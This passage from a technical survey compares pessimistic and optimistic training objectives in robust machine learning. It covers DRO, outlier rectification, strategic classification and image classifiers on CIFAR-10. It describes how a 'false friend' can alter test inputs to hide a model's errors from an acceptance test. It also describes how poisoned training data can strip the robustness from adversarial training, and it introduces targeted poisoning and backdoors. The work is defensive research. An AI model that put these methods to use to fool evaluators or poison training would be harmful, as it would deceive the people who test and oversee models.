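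since P is one of the candidates open to both kinds of inner player. A min-max defender whose training ends at 0.3 therefore knows that the loss in use will be at most 0.3. A min-min defender whose training ends at 0.3 knows only that it will be at least 0.3.

A lower bound still has its uses. Write $V_{\max}$ and $V_{\min}$ for the final values of the two training problems, and $\theta_{\max}$ for the min-max model. No choice of parameters can bring the loss on P below $V_{\min}$, so a high $V_{\min}$ means that the defender needs a different kind of model. The two values together also limit how far the min-max model falls short of the best possible one:

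$$L_P(\theta_{\max})-\min_\theta L_P(\theta)\;\le\; V_{\max}-V_{\min}$$

The min-min model has no such limit, and its loss can even exceed $V_{\max}$.

Wang and Wang (2022), in *Distributional Robustness Bounds Generalization Errors*, use the upper bound to explain why pessimistic training tends to carry over to new data. Ordinary training minimises the loss on a sample, which need not be an upper bound on the loss in use. They warn that the size of the set is hard to get right. If it is too small, P may lie outside it and the bound fails, and if it is too large, the bound may be far above the real loss. They also note that min-max training controls the loss only from above, though that is the side a defender worries about.

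Like the bound behind friendly training, both of these bounds depend on how well the search works. If PGD stops below the true maximum, the value it finds can be too low to be an upper bound, and if a helpful player stops early, the value it finds can be too high to be a lower bound.

### Distributionally robust optimisation

The min-max problem over distributions is called distributionally robust optimisation (DRO). Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024) report in *Distributionally Robust Optimization* that it is usually credited to Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 studied how much stock a newsvendor should buy when only the mean and variance of demand are known.

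Scarf's set contained every distribution with the given mean and variance. Very different distributions can share both, so a set like this stays large however much data the defender collects. Later sets contain the distributions close to the observed sample, and the defender can shrink them as the sample grows. In some of these sets, the inner player reweights the examples, so it can make a rare one count for more but can't add a new one. In others, which use optimal transport, it moves data points, with a penalty that depends on the distance. Standard adversarial training is the case in which every point can move by up to ε.

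That last set contains altered versions of the training sample but usually not the distribution the sample came from, so the training loss under attack doesn't bound the loss on new inputs. The gap that Schmidt and colleagues found between attacked training images and attacked test images shows how much this can matter. A set wide enough to cover sampling error as well as the attack would restore the bound but make it looser. Kuhn and colleagues consider the statistical properties of DRO underexplored.

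### Whether the data changed before or after training

Robust statistics, the study of estimates that withstand bad data, gives a reason to use min-min training even though the bounds alone count against it. Blanchet, Li and colleagues (2024) argue in *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics* that the right formulation depends on the order of moves. In DRO, the defender trains on clean data and the environment shifts afterwards. The defender can't respond to the shift, so it prepares for the worst one. In robust statistics, the data are contaminated before training and the model will be used on clean data, so the statistician can try to undo the contamination.

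To do so, the statistician draws up a rectification set, 𝓡, of distributions that the data may have had before the contamination, and picks a model and a distribution that fit each other best:

$$\min_\theta\;\min_{Q\in\mathcal{R}}\;L_Q(\theta)$$

Bi and Zhang's learner for noisy inputs works on the same principle. Blanchet and colleagues nevertheless describe the contest between the defender and whoever contaminated the data as zero-sum, so a min-min training objective can be part of a zero-sum game. The inner minimisation represents the defender's own cleaning of the data, which happens after the opponent has contaminated it.

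The order of moves is a reason for optimism but doesn't prove that optimism works. A second mover who knew the clean distribution could simply train on it, but a real statistician sees only the contaminated sample, which may be compatible with several clean distributions. The bounds also don't depend on the order of moves. If the clean distribution is in the rectification set, the maximum loss over the set is an upper bound on the loss in deployment, and the minimum is a lower bound.

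Timing affects which candidates are plausible. The worst candidates in a wide set are often those in which outliers (points far from the rest) are genuine and more common than in the sample. Such candidates are a reasonable concern for future data, but an unlikely explanation of a sample containing a mistyped number.

### An example with five numbers

Suppose a defender wants to estimate the centre θ of the sample 1, 2, 3, 4, 100, and the loss is the average squared distance from θ to the points. The mean, 22, minimises this loss. Now suppose an inner player drops one point before the averaging.

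A helpful player drops the point furthest from θ. The defender and this player do best by dropping 100, which leaves 1, 2, 3 and 4, with a centre of 2.5 and a loss of 1.25. A hostile player drops the point nearest to θ. For any θ between 3.5 and 52 that point is 4, so the defender has to fit 1, 2, 3 and 100. The best centre is then 26.5, with a loss of 1,801.25. (A player who drops a point at random gives the plain mean back. Wang and Wang prove the general version, that averaging over candidate distributions amounts to training on the average candidate.)

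The loss in use depends on what the 100 was:

| Data in use | Plain mean, 22 | Min-min, 2.5 | Min-max, 26.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 (the 100 was a corruption) | 381.5 | 1.25 | 577.25 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 100 (the 100 was real and recurs as often) | 1,522 | 1,902.25 | 1,542.25 |
| 1, 2, 3, 100 (the 100 was real and recurs more often) | 1,821.5 | 2,377.25 | 1,801.25 |

If the 100 is a typing error, min-min is right and the other two are far off. If it is a real case that may recur, such as a very large insurance claim, min-min gives the worst centre of the three. The plain mean does slightly better than min-max if the 100 turns up as often as it did in the sample, and min-max is best only if the 100 becomes more common. But the min-max guarantee holds in every row, since its loss never exceeds 1,801.25. The min-min defender sees a training loss of 1.25 in all three cases and can't tell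 from the five numbers which case is true.

The size of the budget also matters. A helpful player uses its budget even when nothing is wrong, so on the clean sample 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 it drops an end point and shifts the centre from 3 to 2.5 or 3.5. If the sample is 1, 2, 3, 100, 100 and the player can drop only one point, one 100 stays and the min-min centre is 26.5. If the player can drop two points from the original sample, 1, 2, 3, 4, 100, it drops 100 and either 1 or 4, which gives a tie between centres of 3 and 2. Blanchet and colleagues note in their review that optimistic problems are typically non-convex, so a defender may also get stuck at a poor solution. A min-max problem stays convex whenever the loss is convex in the parameters.

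Statisticians measure this kind of fragility by the breakdown point, the smallest share of the sample that an attacker must corrupt to move the estimate arbitrarily far. For five numbers, the breakdown point is one fifth for the plain mean, two fifths for min-min with one dropped point, and three fifths for the median.

The median is itself the solution of a min-min problem, as Blanchet and colleagues report from work by Jiang and Xie. The inner player gives each of the n points a weight ωᵢ, subject to Σ 1/ωᵢ = n². Equal weights of 1/n meet this condition, and the player can lower one weight only by raising others. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

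$$\min_{\omega}\;\sum_i \omega_i(\theta-x_i)^2=\Big(\frac1n\sum_i|\theta-x_i|\Big)^2$$

so the defender ends up minimising the average absolute distance, which the median does. At a centre of 3, the player cuts the weight of the 100 from 0.2 to about 0.04.

### Moving outliers back

A helpful player can also move outliers instead of dropping them. Analysts usually remove outliers before fitting a model. Because this removal ignores the model, it may discard useful points or miss harmful ones. *Automatic Outlier Rectification via Optimal Transport* (Blanchet, Li and colleagues, 2024) instead moves outliers and fits the model jointly. Its rectification set contains every distribution the player can reach by moving data at an average transport cost of at most δ, where the cost of moving a point a distance t is $t^r$, with r between 0 and 1.

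With an exponent below 1, each further unit of distance adds less to the cost than the one before. For r = ½, the cost of moving one point 96 units is 9.8, while the cost of moving four points 24 units each is 19.6, although the total distance is the same. A squared cost reverses the order, with 9,216 for the single long move and 2,304 for the four shorter ones. The concave cost therefore favours moving a few points a long way and leaving the others where they are.

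Blanchet and colleagues prove this when the loss is the distance from the centre. The player moves the furthest point all the way to θ, then the next furthest, and so on until the budget runs out, when it may move only part of the last point's weight. In the five-number sample, with θ = 3 and r = ½, moving the 100 costs 9.85 and removes 97 units of loss, or nearly 10 per unit of cost. Moving the 1 costs 1.41 and removes 2 units, or about 1.4 per unit. Under a squared cost, the first small step of any point costs almost nothing, so the player nudges every point towards the centre, including the good ones. When Blanchet and colleagues fitted a line to partly corrupted points, the squared cost gave the wrong line at every budget, while the concave cost gave the right one.

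Training alternates between the two players. The algorithm sorts the examples by their current loss, works out which ones can be moved within the budget, and takes a gradient step on the rest. The budget is fixed, but the number of examples it covers changes as the model changes.

The main test used nearly 2,000 sets of US stock-option prices from 2019 to 2021, which a financial-data firm had selected for their significant outliers. The task was to fit a surface to implied volatility (the price fluctuation the market expects), which should vary smoothly with an option's strike price and expiry date.

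| Method | Mean error | Median error | 95th percentile of error | Mean roughness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary smoothing | 29.4% | 23.2% | 67.7% | 20.2 |
| Remove outliers, then smooth | 23.6% | 17.2% | 60.2% | 7.5 |
| Joint rectification, δ = 0.01 | 22.5% | 17.0% | 53.5% | 6.5 |

Most of the improvement over ordinary smoothing comes from handling outliers, whether jointly or in two stages. Joint rectification has nearly the same typical error as the two-stage method and improves mainly on the worst surfaces. The test prices came from the same contaminated sets as the training prices, so a method that rightly ignores an outlier may still score badly on it, and the comparison could understate the benefit.

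A second experiment avoids this difficulty because Blanchet and colleagues corrupted the data themselves, so they could compare the results with the true surface. They multiplied a share of the prices of options on the German DAX index by 10 and trained neural networks on the corrupted data. Rectification lowered the average root-mean-square error from 0.077 to 0.075 with 20% of the prices corrupted, and from 0.168 to 0.141 with 40%. Their theorems describe the player's best move but don't limit how far the fitted model can be from the right one, so the evidence for the method's accuracy comes from experiments like these.

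### The objection that optimism isn't robust

Chan, Van Parys and Bennouna (2024), in *From Distributional Robustness to Robust Statistics*, object that a min-min problem is the opposite of a robust formulation in the classical sense. Its supporters defend it on the grounds that it reproduces estimators that have performed well, which justifies it only by its resemblance to them. Chan and colleagues want to derive the estimator from what the defender knows about the corruption.

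They begin with an attacker who can move a share α of the clean distribution's mass anywhere, after which the defender receives n samples. The defender then lists every clean distribution that could lie behind them. Write $\hat P$ for the observed sample and $P_\theta$ for the clean distribution with parameter θ. The list is

$$S_{r,\alpha}(\hat P)=\big\{\theta:\ \text{some } Q \text{ has } \mathrm{KL}(\hat P,Q)\le r \text{ and } \mathrm{TV}(Q,P_\theta)\le\alpha\big\}$$

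Here Q is a possible corrupted distribution. The total variation distance TV is the share of mass the attacker would have had to move. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL measures how surprising the sample would be if it came from Q, and r sets how much surprise the defender tolerates.

Chan and colleagues prove that no smaller confidence set gives the same guarantee. If a method varies continuously with the data and its chance of missing the true parameter falls faster than $e^{-rn}$ as the sample size $n$ grows, its confidence set always contains this one. For continuous data, this set must be enlarged slightly to meet the requirement itself. A defender can then plan for the worst distribution in the set. The resulting solution can do well even if the set misses the true distribution, but proving this usually requires extra conditions on the loss.

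If the defender assumes nothing about the clean distribution, the worst-case squared error is infinite for every centre, because a small share of the clean data could lie arbitrarily far away. It therefore can't be used to choose a centre. With a bounded loss, the worst case is finite and can be minimised, but doing so gives extra weight to the points with the largest losses. Outliers then count for more, because the defender has no grounds for treating them as corruptions.

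Suppose that clean data follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and that the attacker has corrupted at most a quarter of the sample. If the sample is large, with four fifths of its values near 2.5 and one fifth at 100, the centre can't be near 100, because then four fifths of the data would have to be corrupt. The values at 100 must therefore be the corrupted ones, and a pessimist who accepts these assumptions will discount them just as an optimist would.

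Chan and colleagues work this out for a single unknown centre and a symmetric, log-concave curve, a family that includes the normal distribution. They show that an interval around an estimator that Peter Huber proposed in 1964 is, in the worst case, as short as any fixed-width interval with the same guarantee can be. For normal data, Huber's estimator is the θ that solves

$$\sum_i \mathrm{clip}(x_i-\theta,\,-k,\,k)=0$$

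where "clip" cuts off any value beyond ±k. Nearby points count in full, and distant ones pull with a fixed maximum force. For the five numbers, k = 10 gives a centre of 5 and k = 2 gives 3, and changing the 100 to a million would affect neither. Without corruption, the best choice for normal data is the mean. If there is corruption but the defender asks only that the chance of a miss should eventually vanish, at no particular speed, the median is enough.

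Corruption limits how accurate any of these estimators can be. With normal data and α = 0.1, an attacker can move a tenth of the mass from below the centre to far above it. The median is then at the 60th percentile of the clean data, about 0.25 standard deviations too high, and more data doesn't reduce this error.

Demanding high confidence makes this worse. With α = 0.1 and r = 0.43, the least favourable sample is compatible with a centre between −2 and −0.83 or between 0.83 and 2, but not with one between −0.83 and 0.83, so Huber's interval must run from −2 to 2. Once r reaches about 0.51, no finite interval can meet the requirement. If half the data may be corrupt, no finite interval can meet it at any r.

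Chan and colleagues conclude that DRO is conservative because its users assume nothing about the clean distribution, not because it plans for the worst case. They don't discuss whether assumptions like a bell-curve distribution are justified in practice, and their set is generally hard to compute once a defender makes such assumptions.

Optimistic formulations have a comparable result. Blanchet and colleagues' review derives it from a 2022 theorem by Zhu, Jiao and Steinhardt about estimating a mean μ in d dimensions. It assumes that the clean data has tails no heavier than those of a normal curve with scale σ, and that an attacker has corrupted at most a share ε. The rectification set admits only "resilient" distributions, whose mean hardly moves when somebody deletes a small share of the mass. With probability at least 1 − 3η, the min-min estimate then satisfies

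$$\|\hat\theta-\mu\|\;\le\; C\sigma\left(\varepsilon\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}+\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\eta)}{n}}\right)$$

for a constant C, and no estimator can have a better dependence on ε, d and n.

This guarantee depends mainly on the restriction to resilient distributions, whose means barely move when a small share of their mass is deleted. If two such distributions agree on all but a small share of their mass, deleting that share from each leaves the same distribution, so their means must be close. Apart from sampling error, any candidate in the set would therefore have given a good centre, and it matters little that the helpful player chose the most favourable one. Chan and colleagues' guarantee also comes from restricting what clean data can look like, which excludes candidates in which distant outliers count as genuine data. Without such a restriction, a min-min problem has only the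 lower bound.

Optimism is safer when the learner can collect more data. Kuhn and colleagues note that optimistic versions of DRO give rise to upper-confidence-bound algorithms, which are common in reinforcement learning and try whichever option has the highest plausible payoff. If the learner overestimates an option and tries it, it soon gets worse results than expected and lowers its estimate. A defender who trains once on a fixed dataset can't correct overestimates this way.

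### Assumptions, guarantees and failures

| Formulation | What it assumes | What follows | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Min-max | The set contains the data in use, and the search finds the maximum | The loss in use is at most the training value | New data lies outside the set |
| Attacker that maximises the score gap (BETA) | The search finds the largest gap | The attacker finds an error whenever the budget allows one | The search stops too soon |
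| Friendly training | The search finds an error wherever one exists | An upper bound on the robust risk | The search misses an error and returns a low loss |
| Defender's change with a certificate (A5) | The attacker stays within its budget around the changed input | The attack can't change the answer | The attacker restores an original outside that budget |
| Machine teaching | The teacher knows the target and the learner's rule | The learner reaches the target, with as few examples as the teaching dimension | The teacher has the wrong value for the learner's weight penalty |
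| Unrestricted min-min | The set contains the data in use, and the search finds the minimum | The loss in use is at least the training value | The 100 is real, so a training loss of 1.25 becomes 1,902.25 |
| Outlier rectification by optimal transport | The points with the largest losses are corruptions, and δ suits their number | The best correction for a given model, with no bound on the error | The outliers are real cases that recur |
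| Min-min over resilient distributions | Clean data has light tails, and the corrupted share is small | An estimate close to the true mean, with high probability | Real data has heavy tails |
| Confidence set for a known family (Chan and colleagues) | The family is right, and the corrupted share is at most α | A set that contains the true parameter, with high probability | The family is wrong, or half the data is corrupt |

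## When a low inner loss misleads the defender

A helpful inner player gives the defender only a lower bound on the loss in use, and a low value is easy to produce. An attacker can exploit this by altering the acceptance test images or the training data to make the loss low.

### Hiding errors from an acceptance test

The false friend that Tao and colleagues describe can hide an error with a small change. For example, a linear classifier with weights (0, 6) gives the input (0.5, −0.1), whose label is +1, a margin of −0.6, so its answer is wrong. With ε = 0.2, the false friend can raise the second coordinate to 0.1, which makes the margin +0.6. The tester then records a correct answer, but the model will still fail on unaltered inputs of this kind.

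A false friend can reach the test data in several ways. Many testers collect images from the internet and check only the labels, so they would miss altered images that are labelled correctly. Tao and colleagues also imagine someone posing as a road cleaner and altering the signs on a route that self-driving cars must complete to get a permit.

Their measure of the danger is the hypocritical risk, H, the share of inputs that the model gets right after the most helpful permitted change. H counts inputs that the model already got right, so it is more informative to look at h, the share of the model's errors that a false friend can hide. Let e be the ordinary error rate and a the share of correct answers that a hostile attacker can break. Splitting the inputs into those the model gets right and those it gets wrong gives

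$$R = e+(1-e)\,a,\qquad H = 1-e\,(1-h),\qquad S \;\ge\; (1-e)\,a+e\,h$$

R is the robust risk, and S is the stability risk, the share of inputs on which some permitted change alters the model's answer. R doesn't depend on h, because an error counts in full whether or not somebody could hide it. Minimising R therefore doesn't directly reward making errors harder to hide. Minimising S does, and TRADES comes close to minimising S by penalising any change in the model's predictions when the input changes within the budget.

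The table gives results on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255. The last column follows from the other two.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy with a false friend | Errors hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network with random weights, untrained | 8.6% | 99.6% | 99.5% |
| ResNet-18, trained on random labels | 9.8% | 100% | 100% |
| ResNet-18, ordinary training | 94.4% | 100% | 100% |
| ResNet-18, trained against PGD | 84.1% | 96.9% | 81% |
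| ResNet-18, trained with TRADES | 81.1% | 95.2% | 75% |

A network that learned random labels passes a test with a 99.9% threshold, and an untrained network can almost pass it. Adversarial training helps, but a false friend can still hide about four in five of the PGD network's errors. Tao and colleagues found that, on the same misclassified images, it was much harder to push the network towards a chosen class than towards the right one. A likely reason is that a trained network often ranks the right class a close second.

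They also trained networks with a penalty on the difference between the predictions for an image and for its most helpful alteration. At a given clean error rate, false friends could hide fewer of these networks' errors than of those made by networks trained with TRADES. This held on every dataset they tried, but a stronger penalty raised the clean error rate. They recommend TRADES for a defender who also faces hostile attackers. For nearly half of the errors made by a specially designed architecture, they could certify that no false friend within the budget would hide them.

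A tester could instead attack the test images and require high robust accuracy. Tao and colleagues leave open whether a false friend could fake that too. Moon and colleagues' defence for uploaded photographs suggests that a false friend could, because the defence raised accuracy under attack by altering the images before the attack.

### A bound for tampered training data

Adversarial training offers protection when an attacker has altered the training inputs. In *Better Safe Than Sorry*, Tao, Feng and colleagues (2021) consider an attacker who moves each training input by at most ε and leaves its correct label unchanged. The attacker wants a model trained on this data to do badly on clean inputs.

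Let p be the attacker's change, so that the defender receives x + p. If the defender runs adversarial training with a budget of at least ε, one of the moves open to the inner player is −p, which restores the original input. The worst loss can't be lower than the loss from that move:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\ell\big(f_\theta(x+p+\delta),y\big)\;\ge\;\ell\big(f_\theta(x),y\big)$$

Averaging over the data shows that the robust risk on the tampered data, measured with the same loss, is an upper bound on the ordinary risk on the original data. This holds for any classifier and any data distribution, whether the attacker raised or lowered the loss, as long as the defender's budget is at least as large as the attacker's. With a smaller budget, the inner player can't always undo the tampering, so the bound is no longer guaranteed. With a larger one, the bound holds but may be far above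 the actual risk.

Tao and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 and a budget of 8/255 for both sides. The table gives clean test accuracy after training on data with different kinds of tampering.

| Training method | No tampering | Each image pushed towards a wrong class | Each image pushed towards its own class | One helpful pattern per class | One random pattern per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
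| Ordinary | 94.6% | 15.7% | 61.4% | 13.6% | 10.1% |
| PGD | 85.2% | 84.2% | 86.7% | 83.2% | 84.6% |
| Friendly | 87.4% | 86.1% | 89.0% | 84.2% | 87.8% |

The random patterns took about six seconds to make and required no model, yet they reduced ordinary training to guessing. A pattern shared by every image in a class is the easiest clue to learn, and it is missing from the test images. The patterns that lower the loss do nearly as much damage for the same reason. (Unlearnable examples, which data owners release to stop others from training on their data, also work by lowering the loss.)

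On tampered data, adversarial training recovers nearly all the accuracy it would have reached on untampered data. Adding random noise to the training images did much less, so the inner player has to search for the worst change. Friendly training did better than PGD against most of the attacks, which Tao and colleagues attribute to its tighter bound, but it was also about two points ahead on untampered data. As usual with adversarial training, a defender whose data turns out to be untampered loses seven to nine points of accuracy.

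The inner player must also be able to change the right part of the input. In a dataset that Shah and colleagues built, each image has a handwritten digit above a CIFAR-10 photograph, and either half identifies the class. Ordinary networks learn only the digit, so they do no better than guessing when the digits are randomised. Adversarial training that let every pixel change by up to 0.3 didn't fix this. Tao and colleagues let the digit half change completely and kept the photograph fixed. For one network, this raised accuracy with randomised digits from 49.1% to 91.2%. This approach requires the defender to know which half is misleading.

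### Helpful tampering that leaves the model fragile

The bound covers only ordinary risk. If the inner player uses its whole budget to undo the tampering, none is left to simulate an attack on the finished model. *Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?* shows how a poisoner can exploit this.

Its theoretical model has one strong feature, with average y, and d weak features, each with average ηy, where η is small. Every feature has independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. The most accurate linear classifier on clean data has weights (1, η, …, η), while a robust one ignores the weak features and has weights (1, 0, …, 0).

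Suppose η = 0.01, σ = 1/3, d = 30,000 and ε = 0.02. The strong feature adds 1 to the first classifier's average margin and the weak features together add 3, so the classifier is almost never wrong on clean data. But an attacker can move the average of every weak feature from 0.01 to −0.01, which changes their combined contribution from 3 to −3 and cuts accuracy to about 0.1%. The robust classifier is still about 99.8% accurate under the same attack.

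Adversarial training with a budget of 0.02 finds the robust classifier both on untampered data and on data where a poisoner has shifted every feature by 0.02 away from the label. After this shift, the weak features average −0.01. The inner player can make them harmful whichever sign the defender gives their weights, so the defender does best to ignore them.

If the poisoner shifts every feature by 0.02 towards the label, the averages become 1.02 and 0.03. The inner player can only move them back to their original values of 1 and 0.01. The defender therefore fits the ordinary, fragile classifier with weights (1, η, …, η), even though it ran adversarial training at the usual budget. The poisoner has lowered the loss on every training example but removed nearly all the robustness.

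A larger training budget solves the problem. With 0.03, the inner player can bring the weak features' averages down to 0, and the defender goes back to ignoring them. In general, this model requires a budget of ε + η, and anything less produces a classifier that relies on all the weak features. A defender who doesn't know η can use 2ε, which is enough for any data distribution, because half the budget can undo the tampering and the other half can simulate the attack:

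$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le 2\varepsilon}\ell\big(f_\theta(x+p+\delta),y\big)\;\ge\;\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),y\big)$$

This guarantees an upper bound on the robust loss, but the bound may be high. If training at twice the budget ends with a high loss, the defender has learned little about the robust loss.

Experiments on CIFAR-10 show the same pattern. The poisoner could change each pixel by up to 8/255, and the test attack had the same limit.

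| Tampering | Training budget | Clean accuracy | Under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8/255 | 82.2% | 47.0% |
| Raises the loss | 8/255 | 77.4% | 46.1% |
| Lowers the loss | 8/255 | 88.1% | 35.4% |
| Lowers the loss | 14/255 | 80.0% | 48.6% |

A defender who checks only clean accuracy would conclude that the third dataset is the best. The same perturbations reduced accuracy under PGD by 12 to 14 points on five other network designs, so the poisoner doesn't need to know which design the defender uses. The attack worked best when the poisoner computed the perturbations on a slightly robust network, trained briefly against a budget of 2/255.

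To check this explanation, the researchers built training sets in which only the fragile features a given network had learned could predict the label. They then trained new networks on these sets and tested them on ordinary images. A new network reached 56.8% accuracy when the features came from the poisoned network and 27.5% when they came from a network trained on clean data. The poisoned network had evidently learned far more from fragile features.

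The poisoner in these experiments controlled the whole training set, and the attack is weaker when the poisoner controls only part of it. Accuracy under PGD was 50.6% without tampering and 37.6% when the poisoner had altered every image. Accuracy was 43.7% when a fifth of the images were clean, and 50.6% again when four fifths were clean.

The remedy also has drawbacks. The best budget was between 1.5 and 1.75 times the poisoner's, and a defender has to find it by repeating a compute-intensive training run. The remedy also lowers clean accuracy. The 48.6% in the last row is slightly above the result for untampered data, but a network trained on untampered data with the larger budget might also have scored higher.

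### Penalising low loss as well as high loss

A defender can treat unusually low loss near an input as a warning. In *Squeeze Training for Adversarial Robustness*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2022) used gradient descent to search near CIFAR-10 images for low-loss points, which they call collaborative examples. Small changes to the test images reduced an ordinary ResNet-18's average loss from about 0.2 to almost zero. The loss of adversarially trained networks was harder to reduce this way.

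The linear classifier shows why low loss nearby can be a bad sign. Within the budget, the margin can range over 2ε Σ|wⱼ|. At ε = 0.2, that is 0.48 for weights (1.2, 0), 0.8 for (1, 1) and 2.4 for (0, 6). A defender who penalises this range ranks the three classifiers as a min-max defender does. For the hinge loss,

$$\text{worst loss}\;\le\;\text{best loss}+2\varepsilon\sum_j|w_j|$$

Both (1, 1) and (0, 6) have a best loss of 0 in the running example, but that rules out an error only for (1, 1), where the worst loss is at most 0.8. A low inner loss is therefore evidence of robustness only if the loss can't vary much within the budget.

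In a linear model the range is symmetrical, so penalising only the helpful half would give the same ranking. Li and colleagues tried this on neural networks by penalising the difference between the predictions for each image and for its collaborative example. This raised robust accuracy well above the roughly 0% of ordinary training, without using any adversarial examples. But robust accuracy stayed well below that of TRADES, and robust overfitting was worse than with existing methods.

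Squeeze training penalises both halves. With D for the difference between two sets of predicted probabilities and β for the strength of the penalty, the defender solves

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\ell(f_\theta(x),y)+\beta\max_{x',\,x''}D\big(f_\theta(x'),f_\theta(x'')\big)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad p_\theta(y\mid x')\ge p_\theta(y\mid x)\ge p_\theta(y\mid x'')$$

Both x′ and x″ must lie within the budget around x. The constraint makes the first a collaborative example and the second an adversarial one. One round of training goes as follows:

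1. Make two copies of the input and add a little noise to each.
2. From the original and the two copies, pick the point with the highest loss and the point with the lowest.
3. Move both a small step in the directions that increase the difference between their predictions, and pull them back if they leave the budget.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times, then update the model to lower the clean loss plus β times the remaining difference.

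TRADES compares the original input with only one nearby point, which may have a higher or a lower loss. Li and colleagues found that fewer than half of these points were collaborative, and that their share shrank during training.

The table gives averages over seven runs with a ResNet-18. The attack is AutoAttack with a budget of 8/255.

| Method | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, attacked | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, attacked | SVHN, clean | SVHN, attacked |
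|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 82.8% | 47.6% | 57.3% | 24.6% | 89.2% | 46.0% |
| TRADES | 82.4% | 49.4% | 57.9% | 24.7% | 90.2% | 49.5% |
| MART | 80.7% | 47.5% | 55.0% | 25.1% | 88.7% | 45.0% |
| Squeeze training | 83.1% | 50.5% | 58.4% | 25.6% | 90.7% | 50.5% |

Squeeze training improves robustness over the best alternative by between half a percentage point and about one point, which is small but larger than the variation between runs. It also raises clean accuracy. Extra data improves robustness more. With Carmon and colleagues' 500,000 additional images, squeeze training reached 60.8% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, compared with 59.5% for their original method. Without extra images, squeeze training reached only 53.5% on a network of similar size.

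### People who change their own inputs

The false friend and the poisoner mislead the defender because their help is gone by the time the model is in use. In strategic classification, people change their own features after the release of the model that classifies them, so any help they give is present when the model is used.

Researchers usually assume that everybody wants the same answer, as applicants for a loan do, and that the system has to guard against them. Levanon and Rosenfeld (2022), in *Generalized Strategic Classification and the Case of Aligned Incentives*, also consider users who want a correct answer, as they would from a search engine or a recommendation system. A user with features x and private information z replies to a classifier h with

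$$\Delta_h(x,z)=\arg\max_{x'}\;\big[u_h(x',z)-c(x,x')\big]$$

where c is the cost of the change and u is the benefit the user expects from it. A loan applicant expects a benefit if h(x′) = +1, and an attacker if h(x′) is wrong. A user who wants a correct answer expects a benefit if h(x′) matches z, the user's own belief about the right label. Incentives are aligned if some available classifier h makes no more errors on the changed inputs than any classifier h′ makes on the unchanged ones:

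$$\Pr\big[h(\Delta_h(x,z))\ne y\big]\;\le\;\Pr\big[h'(x)\ne y\big]\quad\text{for every } h'$$

This condition is fairly weak. It holds even when changes are so expensive that nobody makes any, and it doesn't ensure that training finds the right classifier.

Whether the replies help depends on what users know. Suppose 100 users can all get either answer from a classifier, and each gets the one they believe is right. If the classifier would have got 80 right without their replies, accuracy rises to 90% when 90 users are correct and falls to 70% when only 70 are. In another of Levanon and Rosenfeld's settings, users adjust their profiles until a recommender fits the items they have already tried. The system has data on many people and each user has a little data about their own taste, so each can supply information the other lacks.

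Levanon and Rosenfeld show that training such a system by putting the changed inputs into an ordinary hinge loss works badly. Users stop as soon as the answer changes, because going further would take more effort and gain them nothing. Everyone who moves therefore ends up at the decision boundary, with a margin of about 0 and a hinge loss of about 1. For example, with a linear classifier whose weight vector has length 1, two users who know their right label and will move a distance of up to 1 might start with margins of −0.1 and −0.9. Both get the right answer, but both have the loss of a borderline error, which hides that the second had to move almost as far as they were willing to.

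Levanon and Rosenfeld build a "strategic hinge loss" on a margin that accounts for the user's reply. If our two users know their labels and will move up to a distance r, the classifier is wrong only when m + r‖w‖ is negative, so a suitable loss is max(0, 1 − m − r‖w‖). This loss is 0.1 for the first user and 0.9 for the second. The formula is the same as the best loss for Bi and Zhang's noisy inputs, but here it bounds the error rate from above because users actually make the helpful move.

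Levanon and Rosenfeld prove generalisation bounds for their loss that are close to those for ordinary classification. They report that the loss worked well on artificial data and on a recommendation task based on a real fashion dataset. They simulated the users' replies in that task, so the experiment doesn't show whether real people would respond as the model assumes. If they do, the system benefits from publishing its classifier, since better-informed users make more useful changes. A defender who faces attackers has an incentive to keep its classifier secret.

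### When a lower loss is a real benefit

Lowering the inner loss helps the defender if the same change will be present when the model is in use, as with Salman and colleagues' patterned landing pad or users who adjust their own profiles. It can also help if the change moves the training data closer to the data the model will receive later. Bi and Zhang's learner does this when it shifts noisy inputs towards their true values. A poisoner who strengthens fragile features moves the training data further away.

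The inner player also has to promote the correct answer. A user with a mistaken belief, or software that protects a wrong prediction, makes an error more stable. If an attacker will move afterwards, the defender needs a low worst-case loss around the chosen point, not just a low loss at that point.

A defender can check for a real benefit by measuring accuracy on data that the inner player couldn't alter in advance. The test should then apply every change, helpful or hostile, that will occur in use, in the same order.

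## Whether injected data can cancel poisoned data

Measuring accuracy on clean data reveals poisoning that makes the model worse in general, but it misses poisoning that causes one particular image to be misclassified or plants a backdoor, because the model still does well on ordinary inputs. Tao and colleagues' bound for tampered data has the same gap, since it limits the average loss on clean inputs, which a backdoor hardly changes. Some researchers have therefore used the poisoner's methods for defence, adding their own triggers, altered examples or noise to the training data.

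### Both sides change the same training data

In targeted poisoning, the attacker alters training images so that the finished model gives a chosen test image x* a chosen wrong label ỹ. Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2021), in *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)*, write the defender's task as the same problem with the opposite sign. Let X be the clean training inputs, p the attacker's change, Δ the defender's change, and θ̂(·) the parameters that training produces from a dataset. The contest is then

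$$\min_{p}\;\max_{\Delta}\;\ell\big(f_{\hat\theta(X+p+\Delta)}(x^*),\,\tilde y\big)$$

The attacker wants a low loss on the wrong label, and the defender wants a high loss. The attacker's and defender's changes affect the model only through their sum, so an algorithm that approximates the attacker's problem can also approximate the defender's.

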